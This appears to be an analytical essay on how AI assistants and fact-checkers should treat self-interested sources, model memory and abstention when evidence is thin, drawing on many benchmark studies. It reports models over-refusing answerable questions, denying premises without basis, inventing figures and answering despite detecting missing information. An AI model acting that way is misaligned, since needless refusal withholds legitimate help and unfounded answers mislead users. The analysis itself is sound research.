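When a claim comes only from a party with an interest in it, the assistant can name that party in the sentence. "Ziwa Water's website gives its staff as 40" is true even if the company employs a different number. A link alone is less effective because many people never open it, as Germain points out in the Scientific American interview. He also mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first in roughly 44% of cases.

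How much a label matters depends on the claim. A firm sets its own prices and opening hours, so its website is a good source for them. The website is a weaker source for claims that the firm's water is safe or that it is the best supplier in the county, because the firm doesn't decide whether those are true.

Official registers can provide a source outside the firm. If a company register shows that Ziwa Water registered in October 2026, the founding date no longer depends on the press release. The staff number is harder to confirm. If the register's clerks copy it from a form the firm filled in, it is still the firm's own claim, although a penalty for false statements would make it somewhat more credible. An entry proves only that someone registered a company, which may never have sold any water. A missing entry is informative only if the register is complete and up to date.

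Searching company registers would probably have exposed Xarumei, since Makosiewicz's account mentions a website but no registered company. Bixonimania would have been missing from any official classification of diseases, but so would a real disease that doctors had only just described. Its absence alone would therefore have justified caution, but not calling it fake.

### The cost to honest newcomers

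One objection to strict rules about sources is that they would hide honest new organisations along with invented ones, because every organisation starts with no independent coverage. If people find suppliers through AI assistants, and the assistants leave out firms that nobody has written about, a new firm may never get the customers that would lead someone to write about it. Makosiewicz raises this problem when he calls Claude's refusals bad news for young brands with little presence online. The rules would also hurt some new firms more than others, because a new firm in San Francisco has far more reporters nearby than one in a small Kenyan town.

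Most of that harm comes from rules that leave the firm out or lead the assistant to deny that it exists. A rule can instead limit what the assistant asserts on its own authority. Someone who asks about Ziwa Water would still learn when it was founded, how many people it employs and what it sells. The assistant would add that these details come from the firm and that a search found no independent source.

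Loose rules can hurt honest newcomers too. Makosiewicz warns that one upset person with a Medium account could change what AI systems tell people about a growing brand. An established company has years of coverage to counter a false story, while a new one may have only its website. Requiring independent confirmation would stop an assistant from presenting either the new company's boasts or a stranger's accusations as fact.

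Makosiewicz advises firms to publish specific facts with dates and numbers, because most of the systems preferred a detailed story to a vague denial. This could help an honest firm, but a dishonest one can follow the same advice. Unless assistants also consider who supplied the details, the firm that publishes the most detail will have the advantage.

Some unfairness would remain even with good labels. If someone asks for the best water supplier in the county, and the assistant has independent reviews of an older firm but only a press release from Ziwa Water, it will probably recommend the older firm even if Ziwa Water is better. It can still list Ziwa Water as a new option whose claims nobody has confirmed. Many customers would reasonably accept Ziwa Water's word on delivery times, but they need a test result from an independent laboratory to know whether the water is safe to drink.

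## Falling back on what the model already knows

When a search finds only a firm's own account of itself, an assistant can still use its prior knowledge. "Prior" can mean either remembered facts about the subject, such as who founded a particular firm, or general expectations about similar subjects, such as that most two-month-old firms are small.

### Remembered facts and general expectations

A model's accurate memory of a subject can justify an answer about it, although the reader gets no source to check. A general expectation about similar subjects justifies only a probability. Suppose 10% of comparable new firms have a staff of 40. If Ziwa Water's press release is twice as likely to give that number when it is true, as in the earlier calculation, the release raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. A probability that low is a good reason to look for a payroll record before repeating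 the number, but it doesn't justify the label "refuted", because a checker that worked this way would reject the claim of every new firm that really had 40 employees.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on additions to the video game Minecraft that are newer than the documents the models can search. One question is whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A model might guess correctly by analogy, but the researchers still want it to abstain, because nothing it has read establishes the answer. That seems right for a yes-or-no verdict, but an assistant could still tell the player that copper tools would probably follow the same rule as iron ones.

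It is often hard to tell whether a correct answer came from memory or from a good guess. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears, and treated the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Some models couldn't answer ordinary questions about a fact at first but could after reasoning step by step. In models built for such reasoning, this happened with 40% to 65% of the stored facts and at most 20% of the others. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by recovering stored facts, and seldom by working out missing ones from general knowledge.

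### What models know that the documents lack

The case for falling back on prior knowledge rests on three premises: models contain a lot of information that a given corpus lacks, they can detect when they have it, and using it is better than giving no answer.

Much of the evidence that models can answer without adequate documents comes from *Sufficient Context*, by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024, published 2025). They call a retrieved text sufficient for a question if it supports at least one plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A system can apply this definition in everyday use because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a text that clearly gives a wrong answer also counts as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings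 of sufficiency agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

When the retrieved text was insufficient, leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. In the remaining cases, they generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

The share of correct answers overstates how much the models remembered. Some questions needed only a yes or no, and another asked which of two bands had more members, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses, but the model had to remember the role. Joren and colleagues believe that memory explains most of the correct answers, but they don't count how many fall into each category.

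Calderon and colleagues measured memory more directly, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably answer questions about 26% to 34% of them when they replied at once, or about 11% or 12% when they reasoned first. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as reliably answered only if it got all four questions about the fact right.

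Models are much less accurate from memory in specialised fields. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models chemistry questions that often required several facts. On average, the models answered 37% correctly from memory, 69% when given the right passages, and 81% when they could search repeatedly. Even on Minecraft, a popular game with a large public wiki, the models that Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tested averaged 24% accuracy without retrieval and 69% with it.

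Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested how well models fact-check nine sets of claims. Their main score is the percentage chance that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50. GPT-4.1 averaged 84 from memory. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75 from memory and 78 with five search snippets per claim.

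The average gain from searching was small, but it varied widely by type of claim. Search snippets made almost no difference on claims built from simple templates, such as which country a city is in, but they raised Llama's score on AVeriTeC's real-world claims from 63 to 74. The model's memory is therefore a better substitute for documents on textbook facts than on claims people dispute.

### Whether models can tell when they know

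A system can safely fall back on what a model already knows only if it can tell the model's knowledge from its guesses. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consistent verdicts are a sign of knowledge. Its test, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), has more than 7,000 claims, including 3,995 about events after the models' training ended. Seven models judged each claim several times without seeing any evidence, and a model counted as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time.

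The table covers the claims from older fact-checking datasets. The first four columns give the share of claims in each state of prior belief, and the fifth is calculated from those four.

| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Confident verdicts that were right | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 61% | 32% | 3% | 4% | 65% | +0.235 |
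| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 19% | 10% | 21% | 72% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 19% | 20% | 38% | 54% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 89% | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 1% | 9% | 85% | 89% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 34% | 2% | 3% | 65% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 46% | 27% | 15% | 12% | 63% | −0.661 |

Every model was right more often when it was confident than when it was unsure. But for five of the seven models, 28% to 46% of confident verdicts were wrong. The models could only answer "support" or "refute", so random guessing would be wrong half the time. Mistral's confident verdicts were much more accurate, but it was confident about only 6% of the claims. The test may understate how well the models signal uncertainty, because the researchers removed every claim that a model declined to judge, and declining is the clearest such signal.

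The claims about new events are a stricter test of consistency, because the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. All of these claims were true, and the researchers kept only those that the models got wrong without evidence, so the results can't show how often models misjudge recent news. Depending on the model, 33% to 95% of the wrong verdicts were the same on every run. The models may have been applying a general expectation, such as that unfamiliar claims are usually false. Repeating the question can't show whether a model is applying a stable expectation like this or recalling something from training.

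The margin in the last column measures how a model weighs its memory against documents:

margin = share of wrong verdicts that accurate evidence corrects − share of right verdicts that misleading evidence overturns

DeepSeek-v3 kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts when it read misleading evidence, and accurate evidence corrected 41% of its confident, wrong ones. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 30% and 31%, so misleading evidence overturned correct verdicts far more often than accurate evidence corrected wrong ones. The published margins add together separate margins for confident and unsure verdicts, which gives the few unsure verdicts as much weight as the many confident ones. Pooling all the verdicts gives margins of about +0.14 for DeepSeek-v3 and −0.36 for Llama3-8B. Size helps, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3 had a margin of +0.50.

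A low margin is a problem for fallback because a thin corpus is often misleading as well as incomplete. If the only page about a subject is false, a model like Llama3-8B will usually accept the page's claim even if it remembers the correct answer. Telling the model to abstain doesn't solve this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested small models with four kinds of text, including passages in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading.

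Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But all their questions had answers, and the retrieved text often contained them, so part of the drop came from models using those answers.

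Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro found the opposite on questions that neither the documents nor the models' training could answer. On average, the 27 models admitted that they lacked the answer to 17% of these questions without retrieval and 56% with one search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered the share to 46%, with almost no gain in accuracy. With retrieval, most models also abstained less often on the answerable questions.

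The kind of text also affects how often models decline to answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that models declined to answer legal questions 95% of the time when the passages were random. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, models declined 74% to 77% of the time, depending on which of three common search methods was used.

A system that searches a document store can detect when nothing in it resembles the question, a sign of ignorance that memory alone doesn't provide. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared a model that looked up facts about a user with one that had learned them through extra training. When a fact was absent, the first model detected this 99% of the time and the second 9%. Instructing the second model to abstain raised its rate to 53%.

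Step-by-step reasoning improves recall, as Calderon and colleagues found, but it can make models worse at admitting ignorance. In the Minecraft test without retrieval, 8 of the 13 models whose reasoning could be switched on or off admitted ignorance significantly less often with it on, and none did so more often. The same reasoning that helps a model recall a fact can also produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

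In Joren and colleagues' method, one model rates whether the retrieved text is sufficient, and the answering model estimates how likely its own answer is to be correct. A simple statistical model combines these into a single score, and the system answers only if the score passes a threshold its developers chose. At the same answer rate, this improved the share of correct answers by up to 2 to 10 percentage points compared with using the answering model's confidence alone. It made no difference for one model on a set of questions where that model was right only 18% of the time. The method can help a system decide when to answer, but it can't show whether the answer came from the text, from memory or from a lucky guess.

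### Whether an answer from memory beats silence

Forbidding models to use their memory has a measurable downside. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions with different kinds of context, including context that didn't justify any of the answers. The models answered first with an ordinary prompt, then with one that told them to rely only on the context.

| Result | Ordinary prompt | Context only |
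|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 57% | 7% |
| Wrong | 31% | 15% |
| Abstained | 12% | 78% |

For every 100 questions, the stricter prompt eliminated about 50 correct answers and prevented about 16 wrong ones. The ordinary prompt is therefore better unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. Someone settling a pub quiz would want the model to answer from memory, but a newspaper deciding whether to accuse a firm of breaking the law should prefer no answer to an unsourced one. The ratio of correct to wrong answers depends on the questions, and it would be much lower for subjects the models know little about.

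*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains a model to abstain when the supporting passage is missing. It contrasts this with Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to fall back on its own knowledge when retrieval misleads it. Abstaining suits a system whose users expect every answer to have a source. Falling back on the model's own knowledge suits a general assistant, provided that it tells users when it has no source.

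### When the corpus and the model have the same gaps

The main objection to fallback is that models learned from much the same web that checkers search. When people have written little about a topic, checkers will find few sources on it, and the model probably learned little about it too.

Suppose a corpus records 60% of the relevant facts and a model can recall 70% of them. If the two were independent, the model could recall 70% of the facts missing from the corpus. But the model could also reach 70% overall by recalling 90% of the recorded facts and only 40% of the missing ones. A developer who measures a model's memory on well-documented subjects will therefore overestimate how useful it is as a fallback.

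The standard evidence for this objection comes from Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), whose PopQA dataset labels each question with its subject's Wikipedia page views. Models of the time struggled to recall facts about less popular subjects, and retrieval helped with those questions.

Calderon and colleagues' results weaken the objection somewhat. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Recall differed much more, with the model reliably answering questions about 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed ones. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. A model may therefore have stored an obscure fact even when it fails to produce it. But every subject in this test had a Wikipedia page, and no amount of reasoning will let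 a model recall a founder whose name never appeared in its training data.

The overlap also means that a model's agreement with a document may add no evidence. If a model learned the staff number from a firm's press release, its answer only repeats the firm's own claim. A model that had learned about bixonimania from the hoax papers would recall it just as it recalls real diseases.

The objection is weaker when the corpus is thin for reasons that don't affect the model's training. A company's assistant may search only a few hundred internal files. Even if none of them gives the boiling point of ethanol, the model can almost certainly supply it, because the fact is missing only from the files the company chose. But the model wasn't trained on the company's unpublished sales figures, so it should fall back on its training only for public facts. Joren and colleagues' results are closer to the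 first case. Many of their questions came from Wikipedia, and the models were given only a few passages on each, so an insufficient text didn't mean the web lacked the answer. Their figure of 35% to 62% is therefore a poor guide to subjects that nobody has written about.

Language is the other important exception, because a model's knowledge doesn't carry over well from one language to another. A model may have learned a medical fact from English pages but fail to use it to check a claim in Swahili, for which the corpus has no suitable document. On real claims in 25 languages, GPT-4.1 scored 63 from memory on Vazhentsev and colleagues' scale, compared with 77 on AVeriTeC's English claims. The two sets contain different claims, so language may not explain the whole difference. On the multilingual claims, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52 from memory, barely better than guessing, and 73 with search snippets.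 Refusals were also common, reaching 58% of non-English inputs in some cases.

A system could translate such a claim into English before checking it against what the model learned in training. Like searching in English, this wouldn't help much with local matters that the English web doesn't cover.

### Labelling an answer from memory

An answer from a model's memory can look like a sourced one. Sun and colleagues describe a claim that the football club Everton would play its final game at its old stadium on 18 May 2025. GPT-4o mini's response gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, called the date plausible based on the planned move and roughly when a season ends, and concluded that the claim should be supported. The claim was true, but the verdict was based only on a general expectation. A reader who saw only the word "supported" would assume that the model had found evidence.

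A checker can avoid this by keeping its verdict on the documents separate from anything the model adds. If the documents don't settle the claim, the verdict stays "not enough information", however confident the model is. An additional line can then give the model's answer and its basis:

- **A remembered fact:** "From memory, without a source: the company was founded in 1998. My training data ends in October 2023."
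- **A general expectation:** "Most firms this new have fewer than 40 employees. I have no information about the size of this one."

The label should come before the answer, because readers may stop once they have what they need. It should also apply to each statement separately. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* scores answers part by part, because sources often cover only part of a question, and a model should then answer that part and abstain on the rest. If an assistant takes a firm's address from its website and the founder's name from memory, a single link at the end of the paragraph would make both look sourced, so the link should go next to the address.

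Software needs the label too, because another AI system may read the answer and pass it on. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) has its models return a decision, an answer, a confidence score and their reasoning in separate fields. Adding a field for the basis of the answer, with values such as "document", "memory" and "general expectation", would let the next system keep the distinction. The field should record how the system produced the answer, because a model asked afterwards may guess. If the system retrieved no text, the value can't be "document". If it retrieved text, a separate attribution check can test whether the text supports the answer.

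If a model reports 95% confidence in a claim but is right only 65% of the time on comparable claims, the claim's label should show 65%. If nobody has measured the model's accuracy on such claims, the label should show that it is unmeasured and give no percentage.

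## When a system should decline to judge

Suppose a checker is right 65% of the time on claims like the one it has to judge. Whether it should give a verdict depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do and what the user would lose without one.

### The threshold for answering

Let *b* be the gain from a right answer, *c* the loss from a wrong one and *a* the cost of abstaining, all in the same units. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering brings *pb* − (1−*p*)*c* on average, and abstaining brings −*a*. Answering is better when *pb* − (1−*p*)*c* > −*a*. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

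answer when *p* > (*c* − *a*) / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer is worth −3. If abstaining is worth 0, the system should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If abstaining is worth −1, the threshold falls to 50%. If abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

Compared with declining to answer, a right answer is better by *b* + *a* and a wrong one is worse by *c* − *a*. The decision depends only on these two differences, so a developer who includes the user's missed benefit in *a* shouldn't also add it to *b*.

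When a checker chooses between "supported" and "refuted", the likelier verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a checker with a 50% threshold almost never abstains. Raising the threshold to 75% makes it abstain whenever the probability that a claim is supported is between 25% and 75%. The two verdicts can also have different thresholds. If a checker loses 9 points for wrongly reporting that a firm was fined, gains 1 for correctly reporting it, and scores 0 for abstaining, it should report a fine only when it is more than 90% sure.

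In the earlier example, Ziwa Water's press release raised the probability that the company employs 40 people from 50% to 67%. That is enough for a verdict at the 50% threshold but not at 75%. The labour inspector's report raised it to 97%, which is enough for either threshold.

A claim that passes the threshold still shouldn't be labeled "supported" if its probability comes mostly from a general expectation, as the 96% for Ziwa Water's clean record did. The formula also needs a measured probability, because an overconfident model will answer many questions it should decline.

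### Whether people with few sources should get more answers

Models are less accurate in low-resource languages and on local matters, so a single threshold for answering gives the fewest answers to people who have the fewest alternatives. One side of the dispute considers this unfair. Someone in London who gets no answer can open another website, while someone in a small Kenyan town who asks in Swahili may have nowhere else to look. Getting no answer therefore harms the second person more, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

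The other side replies that the person in the Kenyan town also has no way to catch a mistake and may act on it, whereas the Londoner may notice that other pages contradict the answer. The table shows how the two considerations combine when a right answer is worth 1 to everyone.

| User's situation | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of silence | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has other sources | 3 | 0 | 75% |
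| Has no other source but could spot a mistake | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Has no other source and couldn't spot a mistake | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| The same, with a more dangerous kind of mistake | 9 | 1 | 80% |

With these numbers, the system should require less confidence to answer the person with no other source than to answer the Londoner when the harm from a mistake is below 7, and more when it is above 7. The right policy may therefore differ between a question about opening hours and one about whether water is safe to drink, even for the same user.

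Another proposal is to require the same answer rate in every language. Suppose a system is confident enough to answer 80 of 100 English questions but only 40 of 100 Wolof ones. To reach 80 in Wolof, it must give another 40 answers that fall below its confidence threshold. If 55% of these are right, users get 22 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −3 and a declined question −1, the extra answers total 22 − 54 = −32, slightly better than the −40 for declining. If a wrong answer scores −5, they total −68, and declining is better.

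I think the second side is right that silence isn't the only harm, but neither side's argument supports a fixed rule for a whole language or region. Both sides also tend to overlook third parties. If an assistant needs less confidence to answer questions about small towns, it will make more false statements about local firms and residents, whatever the person asking would prefer.

### When a system denies the premise

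A system that lacks an answer can still do harm by the way it declines. One question in DeclineCraft, the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the item's wiki page dates from July 2025, and the documents the models could search stopped at 31 March. Those documents listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

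Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the context didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armour existed. Qwen3 32B denied the premise, although nothing it had read or learned ruled the item out. It said that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armour. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, invented a figure of 8.

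A system is often right to deny a premise. If someone asks how many eggs tigers lay, it should answer that tigers give birth to live young, since biology rules out tiger eggs. An old list of horse armour doesn't justify a similar denial, because a new type could have appeared after the list was written.

Thakur and colleagues point out that an AI agent may not notice that a denial has no basis and may pass it on, while a person may already know that the item exists. But people don't always know, and a customer whose assistant says that Ziwa Water doesn't exist may take the firm for a fraud.

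Premise denials made up 32% of the replies to DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions when the models had no documents, 14% after one search, and 18% when they could run up to two more searches. Comparisons between models can depend heavily on whether a benchmark counts these denials as abstentions. After one search, Command A abstained on 70% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35%, but counting denials as abstentions raises those figures to 72% and 74%.

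The counting rule also affects the earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning makes models admit ignorance less often. Without documents, switching reasoning on turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. When denials count as abstentions, the average drop in abstentions disappears. Reasoning therefore made these models more likely to justify declining with a claim they couldn't support, but not more likely to answer overall.

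The prompt may be partly responsible, because it didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the models' knowledge. The researchers haven't tested whether adding this would help, but developers could easily try it.

### Whether searching makes abstention better or worse

DeclineCraft suggests that searching helps models recognise what they don't know. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that searching makes models better at answering but worse at abstaining. The two tests differ in several ways.

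| | DeclineCraft | Over-Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 700 | 594 |
| Unanswerable questions | 300 | 594 |
| Models | 27, in 40 configurations | 9 |
| Why there is no answer | The fact is newer than the documents and the training | Nobody knows, the premise is false, or the question is too vague |
| Effect of denying the premise | Counts as a failure | Counts as abstaining |
| Correct abstention without search | 17% | 55% |
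| Correct abstention with search | 56% after one search | 48% with up to ten searches |

In DeclineCraft, one search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations (each a model with its reasoning mode either on or off) and lowered it in none. In the other test, searching raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%.

The fall in abstention that Xie and colleagues found comes largely from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% without search to 28% with it. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

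Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the kinds of question asked. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two species of water dragon and explained that they might eat the rat. The model could already identify the problem with the question, so the search only gave it material for a bad answer. The question about copper horse armour has no such problem, and a retrieved list that omits copper gives the model a sign that the item is new, which it would not have when working from memory.

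Xie and colleagues excluded questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, assuming that a search would find the new facts. That assumption fails when the corpus is sparse, which is the situation DeclineCraft tests.

How premise denials are scored explains much of the difference in the starting figures. If denials count as abstentions, the DeclineCraft models decline 50% of the unanswerable questions without documents and 70% after one search. The 50% is close to the 55% in the other test. The gain from searching shrinks from 39 points to 21 but remains significant in 32 of the 40 configurations, so the scoring rule can't explain why the two studies found opposite effects.

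The prompts may matter too. DeclineCraft's prompts gave the models a sentence to use when they lacked the answer. When Xie and colleagues added a similar instruction to their prompts, abstention by six search-equipped models rose from 50% to 60% on average, and correct answers fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Separating these explanations would require running both sets of questions with the same prompt and scoring rule.

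The studies do agree that repeated searching can make a system less likely to abstain. In DeclineCraft, allowing up to two more search rounds significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations. In the other test, raising o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches lowered its abstention rate from 52% to 46%, although its answers stopped improving after about seven.

One DeclineCraft question asks about the types of an entity called the Sulfur Cube. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. When it searched further, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same, and described the wrong creature. The extra text may be part of the problem, whoever chooses it. In 11 models, doubling the number of passages from five to ten lowered correct abstention from 57% to 52%, and further rounds lowered it to 45%.

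Documents that say an answer is unknown seem to help models abstain. On unanswerable questions, models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every document they retrieved suggested that the question had no answer, compared with 16% to 20% when none did. Part of this gap may arise because famous mysteries are easier to recognise and also have more pages describing them as unsolved. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for these questions suggested that there was no answer. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the corpus raised abstention by less than four percentage points.

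A checker can't expect this kind of help with Ziwa Water, because nobody publishes a page saying that the firm's staff count is unconfirmed.

### How much accuracy abstention buys

Two figures describe a system that sometimes abstains. Selective accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, and the answer rate is the share of cases in which it answers at all:

selective accuracy = right answers ÷ answers given

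answer rate = answers given ÷ all cases

Coverage is the share of claims a checker judges, and selective accuracy is the share of those judgments that are correct. Multiplying them gives the accuracy when abstentions count as errors. Selective accuracy means little by itself, because a checker that judges one easy claim correctly and declines the rest scores 100%.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, used a set of 95 claims called ECE-Bench to test a checker that can return "uncertain". The checker uses GPT-5.4 with web search, academic search and a tool for running code. It declined to judge 6 claims and got 87 of the other 89 right. Its accuracy is 91.6% if abstentions count as errors, and its selective accuracy is 97.8% on the 93.7% of claims it judged.

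The same model with plain web search answered all 95 claims and got 93 right, or 97.9%. Both systems made two errors, so the abstaining one gave up six right answers without reducing the number of errors. That is a worse result however heavily wrong answers are penalized. If plain search had declined any six claims, its selective accuracy would have been at least 97.8%.

Yang acknowledges that plain search did better overall, and presents the abstentions as caution about weak evidence. The system declined to judge six claims, three true and three false. Five of the six rested on ordinary web pages, but so did most of the claims that the system answered.

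ECE-Bench is a poor test of abstention on a thin corpus. GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 95 claims right without tools, so most of the facts were well known. Abstaining could help only by avoiding an error, because every claim was labelled true or false.

*Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form of the evidence affects whether a model abstains. Two models judged each option in 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions separately as true, false or unknown, working either from memory or from a chain of reasoning built from a database of linked medical facts.

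| Model and evidence | Accuracy when it must choose true or false | Answer rate when it may say "unknown" | Selective accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, memory | 88.9% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5, structured evidence | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, memory | 84.3% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, structured evidence | 93.7% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that structured evidence makes models abstain more selectively. With it, the models abstained slightly more often and their answers were much more accurate. But accuracy improved nearly as much when they weren't allowed to abstain (first column), so most of the improvement came from having the evidence. For every 100 options judged with structured evidence, letting GPT-5.5 say "unknown" eliminated about 2.7 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones. If abstaining does no harm in itself, allowing it is worthwhile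 only when a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good. The evidence was also unusually good, since its makers had built it from experts' explanations of the answers.

DeclineCraft includes questions that a model should decline, so it better shows the consequences of answering or abstaining. After one search, Gemini 3 Flash answered roughly 533 of the 1,000 questions correctly, abstained on 248 and got the rest wrong. These counts treat half marks as half a right answer and any reply to an unanswerable question other than an abstention as an error. Its selective accuracy, the share of attempted questions it got right, was about 71%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention scores 0, Gemini's total is about −120, so a system that never answered would do better. If an abstention loses 1 point instead, Gemini's total is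 about −370, compared with −1,000 for a system that never answered. The researchers chose the share of unanswerable questions, and a different mix would change these totals.

Making a model abstain more often doesn't necessarily make it abstain on the right questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to answer only from documents, correctly declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% before the training. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones, and its answers to those were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for the original model. Other models showed a similar pattern when a strict prompt told them to answer only from a single retrieved passage. They declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of the refusals on answerable questions were mistakes only in a loose sense, because the passage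 often lacked the answer and the models were following the instruction.

### Assistants that hardly ever refuse

Commercial assistants, by contrast, have become less likely to decline. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. In NewsGuard's audits, non-responses fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025.

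A significant problem in an answer doesn't always mean the assistant should have refused the question. Journalists found at least one such problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they assessed from a shared set of questions. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a cited page that didn't support the statement, which an assistant can often correct without withholding the answer. A fifth of the answers had significant accuracy problems. If we count those as wrong, about 80% were right, which is above the 75% threshold.

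Results for individual questions varied widely around that average. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An assistant that almost never declines will answer a question about a changing death toll as readily as one about a settled fact.

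Fewer refusals don't seem to have made the answers worse overall. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The two refusal rates are harder to compare because the earlier study covered only the BBC.

Some models detect that information is missing and answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact and read their reasoning. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions, a Qwen3 model detected the gap in 78% of cases but abstained in only 64%, so in at least 14% of cases it detected the gap and still answered. The researchers then trained models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. Models trained this way abstained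 almost every time they detected a gap.

The rewards used in training set a threshold of their own. Gu and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. In the formula, this means *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *a* = 1, which puts the threshold below zero. A model that is certain a question is answerable should therefore always guess, however unsure it is of the answer. On a question with missing information, abstaining earns 1 point and answering earns nothing. If *s* is the probability that information is missing and *p* is the chance of a right answer when it isn't, abstaining pays when

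*s* > (1 + *p*) / (2 + *p*)

This is between 50% and 67%, depending on *p*. The scheme suits puzzles with a missing number. In a fact-checker, though, it would reward guessing whenever the evidence probably exists but the model can't determine what it shows.

### Responses between a verdict and silence

A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU lists both refusing to answer legitimate news questions and answering in an over-confident tone as faults. An assistant can avoid both by giving a partial answer, explaining what it searched, passing the question to a person or promising to look again.

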